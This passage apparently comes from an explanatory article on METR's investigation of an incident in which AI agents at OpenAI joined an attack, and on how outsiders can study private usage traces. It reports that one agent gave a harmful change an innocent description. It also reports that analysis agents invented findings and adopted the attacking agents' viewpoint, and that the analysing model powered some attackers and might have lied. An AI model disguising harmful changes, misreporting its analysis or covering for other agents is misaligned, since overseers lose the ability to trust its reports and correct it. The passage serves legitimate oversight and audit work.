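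The AI agents that helped with the analysis were another source of error. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a harmful change an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR didn't notice the model lying, but couldn't rule this out.

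### Who can read the traces

Traces from real use can contain private messages, company code or medical records. For this reason, Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the underlying data in the autonomy study, so they relied on Claude's classifications and checked them against internal data where possible. The study also left out groups of actions that came from too few customers, so it can miss rare behaviour, as Clio can.

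As a compromise, outside researchers could write a rubric, and the developer could run a judge with it on its own servers and return only counts. Researchers could then study real use without reading the conversations. They would also need to measure the judge's errors, for example by reading traces from users who had agreed to share them. Those users may differ from everyone else, so the error rates might not apply to the full collection.

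METR had much closer access. OpenAI provided unredacted transcripts, answered questions and added more data when METR pointed out gaps. But METR worked under several restrictions:

- OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and could remove any non-public information from the published report apart from the scope and terms of the work.
- It limited the report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version had over 100. METR paraphrased some of the others.
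- METR couldn't run the main model involved in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

METR writes that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that concern about discouraging future cooperation affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing.

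Losing access to the model limits what anyone outside OpenAI can learn about what caused the agents' behaviour. METR could read what an agent wrote before joining the attack, but it couldn't return to that point, remove a message and let the same model continue.

According to The Decoder, METR wants a fuller inquiry in which independent investigators ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedies address the causes. METR expects that such an inquiry could take weeks or months. All three questions were outside the scope of its six days at OpenAI.
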